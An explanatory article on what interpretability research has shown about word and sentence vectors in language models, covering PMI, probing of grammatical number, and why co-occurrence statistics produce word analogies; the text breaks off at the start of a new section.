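# What interpretability research has and has not explained about word and sentence representations in language models

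## Word vectors, sentence vectors and the questions asked about them

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text, usually to the next word. It works on numbers, so it first replaces each word with a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can have hundreds or thousands of entries. These numbers start out random, and training on text alone adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. Interpretability researchers study what information the trained vectors contain. For example, they ask whether the vector for *boys* differs from the vector for *boy* in some regular way, and whether that difference helps explain why the model produces *boys are* rather than *boys is*.

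The idea of writing a word as a list of numbers is older than language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, trace it to the 1950s, when the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues rated each word for pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control. *Heartbreak* scored 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6. Osgood's scales were chosen in advance, whereas the numbers in a language model come from another 1950s proposal, that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words around it.

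### The distributional hypothesis

Linguists call this proposal the distributional hypothesis. Lenci and Sahlgren's *Distributional Semantics* states it as "Lexemes with similar linguistic contexts have similar meanings." (A lexeme is a dictionary word together with its inflected forms.) They trace it mainly to the American linguist Zellig Harris, who never stated the hypothesis outright but argued in 1954 that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". Harris used "distribution" to mean the sum of all the contexts in which a word occurs. *Oculist* and *eye-doctor* have almost the same contexts, and Harris counted them as synonyms. *Oculist* and *lawyer* share only some contexts, and their contexts differ roughly as much as their meanings do.

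The British linguist Firth (1957) wrote the slogan that most people quote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*. He used the word *ass* as his example because it so often appeared in phrases like *you silly ass*. He also noted that *milk* occurs with *cows* but not with *tigresses*, and that the names of the English months appear in typical combinations, such as *April showers* and *May Day*.

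Firth described a relation between words that occur together, such as *cow* and *milk*, while Harris described one between words that share neighbours, such as *oculist* and *eye-doctor*. The latter two seldom occur together, but either could fill the same gap in a sentence. The distributional hypothesis is that words with shared neighbours have similar meanings, and the raw evidence for it is a record of which words occur together.

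Harris and Firth also disagreed about what a context is. In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) found two distinct theories that textbooks tend to treat as one. Harris wanted linguistics to work from recorded language alone. Firth started from the "context of situation", which includes the speakers, what they are doing and the objects around them. A model trained only on text therefore follows Harris's version, even when its makers quote Firth. Researchers still dispute whether text alone can supply meaning in the full sense. Harris himself saw that the surrounding words don't always distinguish meanings, since people can say *bumped into a pole* after a small accident or after a chance meeting with someone from Poland.

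### From counts to vectors

Two words co-occur when they appear close together in a text, say within four words of each other. Jurafsky and Martin give these co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia for four words and five of their possible neighbours. The totals include only these words, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | pie | sugar | result | data | computer | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
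| cherry | 442 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 486 |
| strawberry | 60 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| digital | 5 | 4 | 85 | 1683 | 1670 | 3447 |
| information | 5 | 13 | 378 | 3982 | 3325 | 7703 |
| total | 512 | 61 | 473 | 5673 | 4997 | 11716 |

Each row is already a vector for its word. Raw counts are a poor guide to association, though, because common words pile up large counts with everything. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, brought into the study of word association in 1989, with pairs such as *doctor* and *nurse* in mind. PMI is the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would by chance:

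$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Here *P(w,c)* is the pair's share of all counts, and *P(w)* and *P(c)* are the individual words' shares. If the words were independent, *P(w,c)* would equal *P(w)* times *P(c)*, so the fraction would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

*Cherry* and *pie* occur together in 442 of the 11,716 counts, a share of 0.0377. *Cherry* has a share of 0.0415 and *pie* 0.0437, so the share expected by chance is 0.0415 × 0.0437, or about 0.0018. The observed share is about 21 times larger, which gives a PMI of about 4.4, the base-2 logarithm of 21. *Information* and *data* co-occur nine times as often as *cherry* and *pie*, but their PMI is only 0.09 because both words are so common in the table that they would co-occur nearly as often by chance. *Cherry* and *computer* have a PMI of −6.7.

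*Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to the same textbook, describes known weaknesses of the measure. Negative values are unreliable unless the body of text is enormous, so many researchers replace them with zero. Rare words also get inflated scores. For example, *strawberry* and *sugar* occur together 19 times and score 5.51, while *cherry* and *sugar* occur together 25 times and score 3.30.

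Widening the window also tends to shift a word's nearest neighbours from words that could replace it to words on the same topic. Jurafsky and Martin report that the nearest words to *Hogwarts* were other fictional schools, such as *Sunnydale*, when the window covered two words on each side, and *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy* when it covered five.

### Similarity, principal components and eigenvectors

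To compare two vectors, researchers multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The result, the dot product, is large when both vectors have large values in the same places. It also grows with the length of the vectors, and in a table of counts frequent words have long ones. Dividing by both lengths removes that effect and gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

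Two vectors have a cosine of 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Using the raw counts for *pie*, *data* and *computer*, the cosine between *digital* and *information* is 0.996, and the cosine between *cherry* and *information* is 0.018.

A real table has tens of thousands of columns, mostly filled with zeros. It can be compressed because much of what it records is redundant, since words that co-occur with *pie* also tend to co-occur with *sugar*. *Distributional Semantics* (Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2024) describes an early success, Latent Semantic Analysis, which Landauer and Dumais applied to word meaning in 1997. This method starts from counts of words in documents and keeps only the few hundred dimensions along which the words vary most. With the shortened vectors, it scored 64.4% on the synonym questions in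 an English test for foreign students, about the same as non-native applicants to universities.

The dimensions that such methods keep are called principal components. If we picture the word vectors as a cloud of points, the first principal component is the direction in which the cloud spreads out most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first in which the cloud spreads out most, and so on.

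Eigenvectors describe the same patterns starting from a table. Suppose that a table of association scores between four words looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| | cherry | strawberry | digital | information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| strawberry | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| digital | −1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| information | −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

We can assign 1 to the fruits and −1 to the computing words, then multiply each row by these four values and add up. The row for *cherry* gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, the row for *strawberry* also gives 7, and the other two give −7. The result is the original list multiplied by 7. A list that this operation only rescales is an eigenvector of the table, and the scaling factor, here 7, is its eigenvalue. The list (1, −1, 0, 0), which contrasts *cherry* with *strawberry*, is also an eigenvector, but its eigenvalue is only 1. Patterns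 with large eigenvalues account for most of a table. With only one number per word, the best choice would keep the contrast between fruit and computing and lose the difference between the two fruits.

The table of dot products between word vectors, taken after subtracting the average vector, links the two descriptions. The positions of the words along a principal component form an eigenvector of that table. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) relies on a stronger result for simple word-vector models, whose principal components follow the leading eigenvectors of a table that is nearly the PMI table. Counts of word pairs therefore determine the geometry of the vectors in these models. A principal component is still only a direction along which the vectors vary widely, and it need not match any property a linguist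 would name.

### Static word vectors, hidden states and sentence vectors

The programs word2vec and GloVe produce static word vectors. Each word gets one vector, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, which is the same in every sentence. (Word2vec learns by predicting neighbouring words, but in effect it compresses a table of PMI values.) A single vector is awkward for a word like *May*, because it has to represent both the month in *May was cold this year* and the verb that asks permission in *May I open the window?*

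Language models also start with static vectors, but then change them. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a vector for each and adds information about its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. BERT, a model used in much of this research, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, so the six tokens of *May I open the window?* yield 72 hidden states, not counting those for the markers BERT adds around a sentence.

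The training task determines which tokens can influence which others. Models that predict the next token, as chatbots do, let each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. BERT learns to fill gaps using the words on both sides. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that BERT's training selects 15% of the tokens, hides most of them behind a blank marker, and scores the model's guesses at them. BERT therefore gives *May* different hidden states in the two sentences above, while a next-token model gives it identical ones because *May* comes first in both. In the next-token model, the hidden states differ only from *was* and *I* onwards. To get a hidden state for the month from such a model, a researcher needs a sentence that puts the context before the word, such as *The frost lasted into May*.

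Hidden states separate the uses of a word when context is available. BERT's vectors for *die*, plotted in two dimensions, form distinct groups for the singular of *dice*, the English verb and the German article. But cosine can be a misleading way to compare hidden states. In the last layer of BERT and other models, even two randomly chosen words can have a cosine close to 1, partly because a few coordinates with very large values dominate the calculation. Researchers usually subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation before computing the cosine.

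A sentence vector is a single vector for a whole sentence. The simplest way to make one is to average the hidden states of the sentence's tokens. Another is to use the hidden state of a special marker that BERT places at the start of every input. BERT was trained to use that marker to predict whether two passages were adjacent in the original text, so the marker's vector reflects that task as well as the sentence.

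### Syntactic, semantic and pragmatic information

Knowing a word involves several things at once. Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in *Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Language Models and Contextual Embeddings*, list its grammatical function, its meaning, what it refers to in the world and its pragmatic function. Interpretability studies mostly sort what they look for under three headings, and one sentence can illustrate them all: *Some of the boys have eaten the cake.*

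Syntactic information concerns how the words fit together. In *Some of the boys have eaten the cake*, the subject *some of the boys* is plural, so the verb is *have* and not *has*. Semantic information concerns the sentence's literal meaning, which here is that there was a cake and boys ate it. Pragmatic information concerns what a speaker conveys beyond that. Most listeners will infer that not all of the boys had cake, and in some contexts they will also hear an accusation. *Not all* isn't part of the literal meaning, since the speaker can add *in fact, all of them have* without contradiction.

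Syntax can be almost independent of meaning. Firth made up the sentence "My doctor's great grandfather will be singeing the cat's wings", which is grammatical but describes nothing sensible. But syntax and semantics also overlap. The ending of *boys* determines the form of the verb, which is syntax, and also means that there is more than one boy, which is semantics.

### Four questions

Studies of what vectors contain ask four different questions.

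1. What can be read out of a representation? Researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a linguistic property from the vector. If it succeeds, the property is decodable.
2. In what form does the representation store it? A property is linearly encoded if a weighted sum of the coordinates is enough to recover it.
3. Does the model use it? This takes an intervention: researchers change the representation inside the model and watch what happens to the output.
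4. Why did training produce it?

The answers to these questions can differ widely, as research on grammatical number shows. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to tell singular from plural in BERT's hidden states. The probes removed nearly all uncertainty about the number of nouns and visible verbs at every layer, so number can be decoded linearly. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together did just as well, which might suggest that BERT encodes number the same way for both.

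Lasri and colleagues then tested whether BERT uses the information about number that probes can decode. They deleted the direction that a probe reads from the hidden states, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover number. Then they gave BERT sentences such as *The boy that holds the keys … to the movies* and compared the probabilities of *goes* and *go*. The two completions form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is acceptable. With number deleted, BERT did worse at choosing the right verb, so it had been using a linear encoding. But it used separate encodings for nouns and verbs, which the joint probe's success had given no reason to expect. Lasri and colleagues conclude that information must be decodable for the model to use it, but can be decodable without being used.

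A much smaller model, Pythia-70M, contains information that it does not use. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied it with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite hidden states as sums of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Removing certain "plural" directions from a plural subject made the model continue with a singular verb. Other plural directions had no effect on the verb, though a probe could read number from them equally well. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that "singular" directions had less influence, and suggest that the model marks plural nouns and leaves singular ones unmarked. A probe's accuracy would not reveal this, because a probe can tell singular from plural whether singular nouns have their own mark or only lack the plural one. Results on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b were similar.

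Larger models also respond to interventions on grammatical number. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies six models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and describes how mirroring the hidden state along a single axis flips correct agreement to incorrect. This is strong evidence that the models use number information at the layer where the effect is greatest.

None of these experiments explains why training produced an encoding of grammatical number, because they all examine finished models. The likely reason is that plural subjects come with plural verbs throughout the training text, so a model that tracks number predicts the text better. To test an explanation, researchers have to derive the representation from the statistics of the text, or alter the text and train again. Karkada and colleagues did both for the names of the months, whose representations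 form a circle in many models. They showed that the circle follows from how often months co-occur, and that it still appears in word vectors trained on text without any sentence that mentions two months. Their derivation explains why the circle exists, but doesn't show whether a language model uses it to work out which month comes five months after November.

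## Why co-occurrence counts produce word analogies

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues noticed that the vectors from their new model, word2vec, could complete analogies by arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the one for *woman* gives a point close to the vector for *queen*. The four vectors form an approximate parallelogram, in which the step from *man* to *king* has roughly the same length and direction as the step from *woman* to *queen*. The same arithmetic works for *Paris*, *France*, *Tokyo* and *Japan*, and for *good*, *best*, *smart* and *smartest*.

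Word analogies, like the circle of months, come from the table of co-occurrence counts and what remains of it after compression. Word2vec's training does not reward analogies, since it only processes pairs of words that occur near each other and an analogy relates four words.

### Word2vec compresses a PMI table

Word2vec gives each word two vectors, *w* for the word itself and *c* for the word as a neighbour of other words. It trains on real pairs, which come from the text, and on fake pairs, which match a word with a randomly drawn neighbour. There are *k* fake pairs for every real one. The model's estimate of the probability that a pair is real depends only on the dot product *x* = *w·c*:

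$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training pushes *x* up each time the pair turns up in the text, and down each time it turns up among the fakes. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), calculated where the two pushes balance. Let *N(w,c)* be the number of times the pair occurs, *N(w)* and *N(c)* the counts of the two words, and *N* the number of all pairs. The fakes should contain the pair about *kN(w)N(c)/N* times, and the pushes cancel when

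$$N(w,c)\,\sigma(-x)=\frac{k\,N(w)\,N(c)}{N}\,\sigma(x)$$

Since σ(*x*)/σ(−*x*) equals *eˣ*, this gives

$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{N(w,c)\,N}{N(w)\,N(c)}-\log k=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

In the small Wikipedia table of the previous section, *cherry* and *pie* co-occur about 21 times as often as chance would predict. The natural logarithm of 21 is 3.0. With five fakes per real pair, we subtract log 5, which is 1.6, to get an ideal dot product of 1.4. Over the whole vocabulary, the two sets of vectors multiply out to a PMI table with log *k* subtracted from every entry. Writing a large table as the product of two narrower ones is called matrix factorisation, and word2vec does it implicitly, without building the large table.

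The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough entries for every dot product to take its ideal value independently of the others. Word vectors never have that many. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words makes about 36 billion pairs, and their longest vectors had 1,000 entries. Vectors this short lose most of the information in the table of ideal values, and whether analogies still work depends on which information they keep.

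Levy and Goldberg tested PMI tables with the negative values set to zero. On a mixed set of analogy questions, the uncompressed rows of such a table scored 65.5%, better than word2vec's best score of 61.9%, so the analogies are already present in the counts. But when they compressed such tables with the standard least-squares method, the best score on grammatical analogies was 44.8%, against 62.7% for word2vec. They suspected that word2vec did better because it penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily, but they could not say which compressed table it produces.

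### Which patterns the compression keeps

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a close relative of word2vec. They gave each word a single vector, replaced the training objective with a simpler curve that matches it when dot products are small, and weighted the pairs so that every entry of the table counts equally. Training then amounts to making the dot products match, as closely as possible in squared error, a table they call *M\**:

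$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

The numerator is the observed co-occurrence minus the co-occurrence expected by chance, and the denominator is the average of the two. *M\** is nearly the same as PMI for pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, but differs from it for pairs that co-occur much more or much less often.

| Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI (natural logarithm) | *M\** |
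|---|---|---|
| never | −∞ | −2 |
| half as often | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| equally often | 0 | 0 |
| twice as often | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 21 times as often | 3.04 | 1.82 |

The top row of this comparison explains the trouble with PMI. Most pairs of words rarely or never occur together, so a least-squares fit to the PMI table mostly reproduces huge negative numbers that carry little meaning. No entry in *M\** can fall below −2.

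A standard theorem of linear algebra gives the best compression of such a table into vectors of *d* numbers: keep the *d* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and discard the rest. In the notation that Karkada and colleagues used in their 2026 paper on the months,

$$M^\star=\Phi\Lambda\Phi^{\top},\qquad W=\Phi\sqrt{|\Lambda|}$$

Each column of Φ is an eigenvector scaled to length 1, and Λ lists the eigenvalues. A word's first coordinate is its entry in the first eigenvector times the square root of the first eigenvalue, and so on down the list. (Training may also rotate the whole cloud of vectors, which changes no distance or angle.)

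The 2025 paper also gives the order in which training learns these components. Each one starts from small random numbers, stays near zero for a while, grows quickly and then levels off. Learning a component with eigenvalue λ takes time of about (1/λ) log(λ/*s*²), where *s*² is its tiny initial variance, so the components with the largest eigenvalues are learned first. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as using a model with fewer dimensions.

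When the model was trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, its first component picked out words from biographies, such as *jones*, *tom* and *david*. The second picked out *government* and *council*, and the third *located*, *adjacent* and *north*. By the hundredth component, the words had no recognisable theme.

The simplified model scored 65.1% on a standard set of analogy questions, and word2vec scored 68.0%. Vectors computed directly from the eigenvectors of *M\**, without training, scored 66.3%. The same method gave 50.6% when applied to PMI with negative values set to zero, and only 8.4% when applied to raw PMI. The simplified model doesn't match word2vec exactly, because the components of real word2vec mix slightly as they grow, and one step of the derivation still lacks a rigorous proof. But Karkada and colleagues turned the puzzle about training into the question of why the leading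 eigenvectors of one table, *M\**, contain parallelograms.

### King and queen worked through

A vocabulary of four words is enough to see the mechanism. Give each word two attributes, *r* for royal (+1) or not (−1), and *g* for male (+1) or female (−1). Suppose that the association between any two words is 0.36 times the product of their *r* values plus 0.16 times the product of their *g* values:

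$$M=0.36\,rr'+0.16\,gg'$$

These numbers are invented. *King* and *queen* agree on royalty and differ on gender, so their entry is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. The full table is:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.52 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.52 |
| queen | 0.20 | 0.52 | −0.52 | −0.20 |
| man | −0.20 | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| woman | −0.52 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The royal values, (1, 1, −1, −1), form an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.44, and the gender values, (1, −1, 1, −1), form another with eigenvalue 0.64. The other two eigenvalues are zero, so two dimensions are enough to reproduce the table exactly.

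To get the word vectors, scale each list to length 1, which turns its entries into ±0.5, and multiply by the square root of the eigenvalue. The royal coordinate is ±0.5 × 1.2 = ±0.6 and the gender coordinate is ±0.5 × 0.8 = ±0.4:

- *king* = (0.6, 0.4)
- *queen* = (0.6, −0.4)
- *man* = (−0.6, 0.4)
- *woman* = (−0.6, −0.4)

Then *king* − *man* + *woman* = (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6, 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4) = (0.6, −0.4), which is the vector for *queen*. Subtracting *man* from *king* cancels the gender component and leaves only the difference in royalty, which is then added to *woman*.

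The arithmetic works because each eigenvector depends on a single attribute. It fails if the table also contains a pattern that depends on the combination of attributes. This would happen if the contexts of *queen* differed from those of *king* in a way that the contexts of *woman* did not differ from those of *man*. For example, suppose the table has a third term, 0.09*rgr'g'*, which is 0.09 times the product of all four values. Every word then has a third coordinate, which is +0.3 for *king* and *woman* and −0.3 for *queen* and *man*. As a result, *king* − *man* + *woman* is (0.6, −0.4, 0.9), while *queen* is (0.6, −0.4, −0.3).

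Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) analysed this situation in *How are linear representations learned?* for networks that learn two binary properties, such as shape and colour. They found that only the interaction between the two properties can stop the differences from being parallel. If ν is the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of the attribute, the cosine between the two differences is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). In the example, ν is 0.09/0.16, or 0.56, so the cosine between *king* − *queen* and *man* − *woman* drops from 1 to 0.28.

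### Why real text should behave like the example

Real text has thousands of words and no list of attributes attached. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, argue that it nonetheless resembles the four-word case. They set out to explain four observations:

1. Analogies already appear in the top few eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table.
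2. They become more accurate as the vectors get more dimensions, and then stop improving.
3. They work better with the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio (PMI) than with the ratio itself.
4. They survive when researchers delete from the text the very word pairs that exemplify the relation, such as *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*.

Their model describes each word by *d* binary attributes. It assumes that every combination of attribute values is a word, and that each attribute affects a word's surroundings independently of the others, meaning that their effects multiply. For example, two words might co-occur 1.345 times as often as expected by chance if they agree on royalty, and 0.655 times as often if they differ. For gender, the factors might be 1.16 and 0.84. *King* and *queen* agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they would co-occur 1.345 × 0.84 ≈ 1.13 times as often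 as expected by chance.

A logarithm turns a product into a sum, so PMI has one term for each attribute. With these factors, PMI is 0.36*rr'* + 0.16*gg'* − 0.08. This is the table from the worked example plus a constant, which cancels in the analogy because it affects all four words equally. With *d* attributes, the PMI table has at most *d* + 1 non-zero eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors contain no interactions between attributes. Analogies are therefore exact, however strong or weak each attribute is.

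Without the logarithm, the product has to be multiplied out:

$$(1+0.345\,rr')(1+0.16\,gg')=1+0.345\,rr'+0.16\,gg'+0.055\,rr'gg'$$

The last term is the kind of interaction that distorts parallelograms. Here it is weak, so it would be the last to enter the vectors as dimensions are added. But if two attributes have strengths of 0.8 and 0.7, their interaction has a strength of 0.56, and vectors with enough dimensions to include an attribute of strength 0.1 will already contain it.

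This explains the first three observations. Attributes dominate the top eigenvectors because every word in the vocabulary has a value for each attribute. Accuracy rises as each further dimension adds another attribute, then levels off once all of them are included. Taking the logarithm helps because it removes the interactions between attributes. In simulations with eight attributes, vectors built from PMI completed every analogy once they had eight dimensions, while vectors built from the plain ratio improved at first but got worse as more dimensions were added.

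Not every combination of attributes is a word, so Korchinski and colleagues simulated twelve attributes, kept a random 15% of the possible words, which removes over 97% of the table, and added noise. Analogies still worked very well, because attributes outweigh noise when the vocabulary is large. An attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, since every entry in the table contributes to it, while the largest eigenvalue of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 100 words to 10,000 multiplies the attribute's eigenvalue by 100 and the noise's by 10. Noise eventually affects the analogies if the vectors have very many dimensions, because the later dimensions contain only noise.

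To test this on real text, they computed vectors for 10,000 words from Wikipedia counts and tried them on Mikolov's 19,544 analogy questions. As predicted, accuracy rose within a small number of dimensions, the logarithm did better than the plain ratio, and the logarithm's accuracy levelled off. They added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, so a pair that never occurs gets −4.6 instead of minus infinity. The levelling off therefore applies to this adjusted logarithm, which is consistent with the low 8.4% that raw PMI scored in the earlier comparison.

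This is good evidence that real counts behave like the model's in several respects. It is weaker evidence for the attributes themselves, because the test compares the shapes of curves and doesn't identify the attributes of *king* or *Tokyo*. Korchinski and colleagues also point out that words with several meanings, such as *bank*, don't fit the scheme, and that some attributes form hierarchies. The next section covers hierarchies, as well as continuous attributes such as time of year, which produce circles instead of parallelograms.

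### Removing the word pairs

The fourth observation comes from an experiment by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*. They tested whether word2vec learns what a capital is from sentences that mention *Lisbon* and *Portugal* together. They took three billion words of web text, deleted every sentence containing both members of any pair in a relation, and retrained word2vec from scratch. In a harsher version, they deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list, so that *king* and *woman* never appeared in the same sentence either. For family words, this removed 2.8 million sentences.

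| Relation | Full text | Pairs removed | Any two words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| family (*king*, *queen*) | 91.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% |
| nationality (*Greece*, *Greek*) | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| capitals of common countries | 61.7% | 53.0% | 51.4% |
| capitals of the world | 49.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% |
| US city and state | 14.1% | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| currency | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| average | 51.9% | 43.7% | 41.2% |

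Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer. Chiang and colleagues controlled for this by adding new sentences that contained only one word of a pair, and the average hardly changed (43.9%).

When Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for pairs such as *king* and *queen* to zero in their Wikipedia co-occurrence table, analogy accuracy fell only slightly. The attribute model explains this result. Deleting that pair changes one entry in the row for *king*, but *king* also occurs with *he*, *father*, *prince* and thousands of other words whose frequency depends partly on gender, and the gender eigenvector combines all of these.

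But the model predicts zero loss only in the limit of a very large vocabulary, and some of the losses in the table are substantial. The score for world capitals fell by more than a third. One error suggests why. For the word that relates to *Spain* as *Canberra* does to *Australia*, the retrained vectors ranked *Barcelona* first, *Valencia* second and *Madrid* fifth. Other contexts were enough to place the answer among Spanish cities, but identifying the capital seems to have depended more on sentences that name the city and the country together.

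### Earlier explanations

Explanations before 2025 mostly started from ratios of probabilities. If we subtract the PMI row of *queen* from that of *king*, the entry for a third word χ is the logarithm of *p*(χ|*king*)/*p*(χ|*queen*), because the overall frequency of χ cancels. So the four rows form a parallelogram exactly when, for every word χ,

$$\frac{p(\chi\mid king)}{p(\chi\mid queen)}=\frac{p(\chi\mid man)}{p(\chi\mid woman)}$$

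*GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation* proposed this condition in 2014. It is plausible for a word like *beard*, which should appear more often near *king* than near *queen*, and more often near *man* than near *woman* by about the same ratio. The condition does not explain why the ratios should match across a whole vocabulary, or why the parallelogram should survive compression to a few hundred dimensions.

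Sanjeev Arora and colleagues offered the first rigorous account in 2016. They modeled a text as generated by a topic vector that drifts slowly through space, with words near its current position more likely to appear. Their proof assumes that the word vectors already exist and are spread evenly in all directions. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, object that measured word2vec vectors are not spread evenly. Korchinski and colleagues add that an even spread would make the main eigenvalues of the PMI table all equal, but they vary widely. These differences also determine which analogies appear first, so assuming an even spread leaves out part of what needs explaining.

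In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) based their account on paraphrase. *King* paraphrases the pair *man* and *royal* if the words found around *king* have nearly the same probabilities as those found where *man* and *royal* both occur. They proved that the vector for *king* then equals the sum of the vectors for *man* and *royal*, plus error terms. One error term measures how imperfect the paraphrase is, and the others measure how far *man* and *royal* depend on each other statistically. An analogy holds if adding the same words to *man* and to *woman* produces paraphrases of *king* and *queen*. This account does not require the vectors to be evenly spread. It does assume that there is enough text for any small group of words to have a known probability of occurring together, and that compression roughly preserves addition, which Allen and Hospedales did not prove for word2vec.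 Ethayarajh and colleagues object that the account lacked systematic evidence that the errors are small for real analogies.

Ethayarajh and colleagues derived an exact criterion that researchers can check against counts. It uses the co-occurrence shifted PMI, which is the PMI of two words plus log *p*(*x*,*y*). A set of word pairs forms perfect parallelograms if and only if three conditions hold. Every pair (*king* with *queen*, *man* with *woman*) has the same shifted PMI, the other two sides of each parallelogram (*king* with *man*, *queen* with *woman*) have the same shifted PMI as each other, and the four word vectors lie in one plane. The theorem assumes that the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, that every word co-occurs with itself at the same rate relative to its frequency, and that the two vectors word2vec keeps for each word are scaled copies of each other. It relates a pair's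 shifted PMI to the negative squared distance between the two words, and in real vectors these two quantities had a correlation of more than 0.5.

The criterion is hard to reconcile with the removal experiment. It depends on how often *king* and *queen* occur together, and the shifted PMI is undefined for a pair that never does. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the analogies in Chiang and colleagues' retrained vectors. The attribute model does cover them, because it derives each vector from a word's relations to the whole vocabulary.

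Allen and Hospedales point out that a PMI table has negative eigenvalues, so a single set of vectors can never reproduce it, and they criticise theories that use only one vector per word. This objection could also apply to the newer work by Karkada and colleagues, who use one vector per word. They answer that the negative eigenvalues don't matter in practice. Of the 10,000 eigenvalues in their table, 4,795 were zero or positive, and a model with 200 dimensions uses only the largest.

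The details of word2vec matter less for analogies than the early theories implied. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, 2023) showed that a much simpler training rule, which only pulls co-occurring words together and pushes random pairs apart, does about as well on analogies and trains up to 50 times faster.

### Objections to the analogy test

All these theories are meant to explain scores on a test that has serious critics. The usual scoring rule excludes the three words in the question, then counts the answer as correct if the right word is the nearest remaining one to the computed point. In the four-word example with the interaction added, the computed point is 1.0 from *king* and 1.2 from *queen*. Because the rule excludes *king*, *queen* is scored as correct even though the four words are far from forming a parallelogram.

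Korchinski and colleagues avoided this by searching the whole vocabulary, including the words in the question, and analogies still emerged on Wikipedia. Excluding those words therefore can't account for the whole effect, but it does make the usual scores an unreliable guide to the geometry. Karkada and colleagues found another reason to distrust the scores. As they gave the vectors more dimensions, the computed point drifted far from the right answer, yet accuracy often stayed high because all the other words had moved away too. In 2020, Louis Fournier and colleagues measured the directions themselves. Differences such as *king* − *queen* and *man* − *woman* were typically closer to perpendicular than to parallel, although more parallel than the differences between mismatched words. The theory's exact parallelogram is therefore an idealisation of a real but fairly weak regularity.

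Another objection is that the test may reward similarity, since *Japan* is close to *Tokyo* whatever *Paris* and *France* contribute. Chiang and colleagues cite Tal Linzen's 2016 finding that choosing a near neighbour was competitive on Mikolov's questions. *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023) cites a related 2017 finding that scores depend on how closely the words in an analogy are related. The attribute model gives a reason to expect parallel differences, but a correct answer doesn't show whether those differences or mere closeness produced it.

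Analogies also fail for many relations. On a broader set of 20 relations, Chiang and colleagues' vectors averaged 18.3% accuracy even with the full text. They scored 3.3% on animals and their shelters (*horse*, *stable*), 3.8% on animals and their sounds, and 1.8% on British cities and their counties. The scoring accepted only one answer per question, which lowers scores, especially on synonyms. But for *horse* and *stable*, the attribute model gives a reason to expect failure. *Queen* differs from *king* in one attribute that has a consistent effect on the contexts of thousands of words. It is hard to think of an attribute that would turn *horse* into *stable* and also *ant* into *anthill*.

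To measure how relations differ in this respect, Karkada and colleagues took the difference between the vectors of the two words in each pair, such as *went* − *going*. They split a relation's differences into a part common to all the pairs and a part that looked like random noise. A few eigenvectors supplied most of the common part. For *went* − *going*, many of these had to do with history and change over time. The greater the maximum strength of a relation's common part relative to the noise, the more of its analogies the vectors completed. But this measurement requires a list of example pairs for each relation. Neither group derives the result from a word's attributes, so researchers still have to test a relation to find out whether the vectors will complete its analogies.

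## Why words for time, place and kinds form regular shapes

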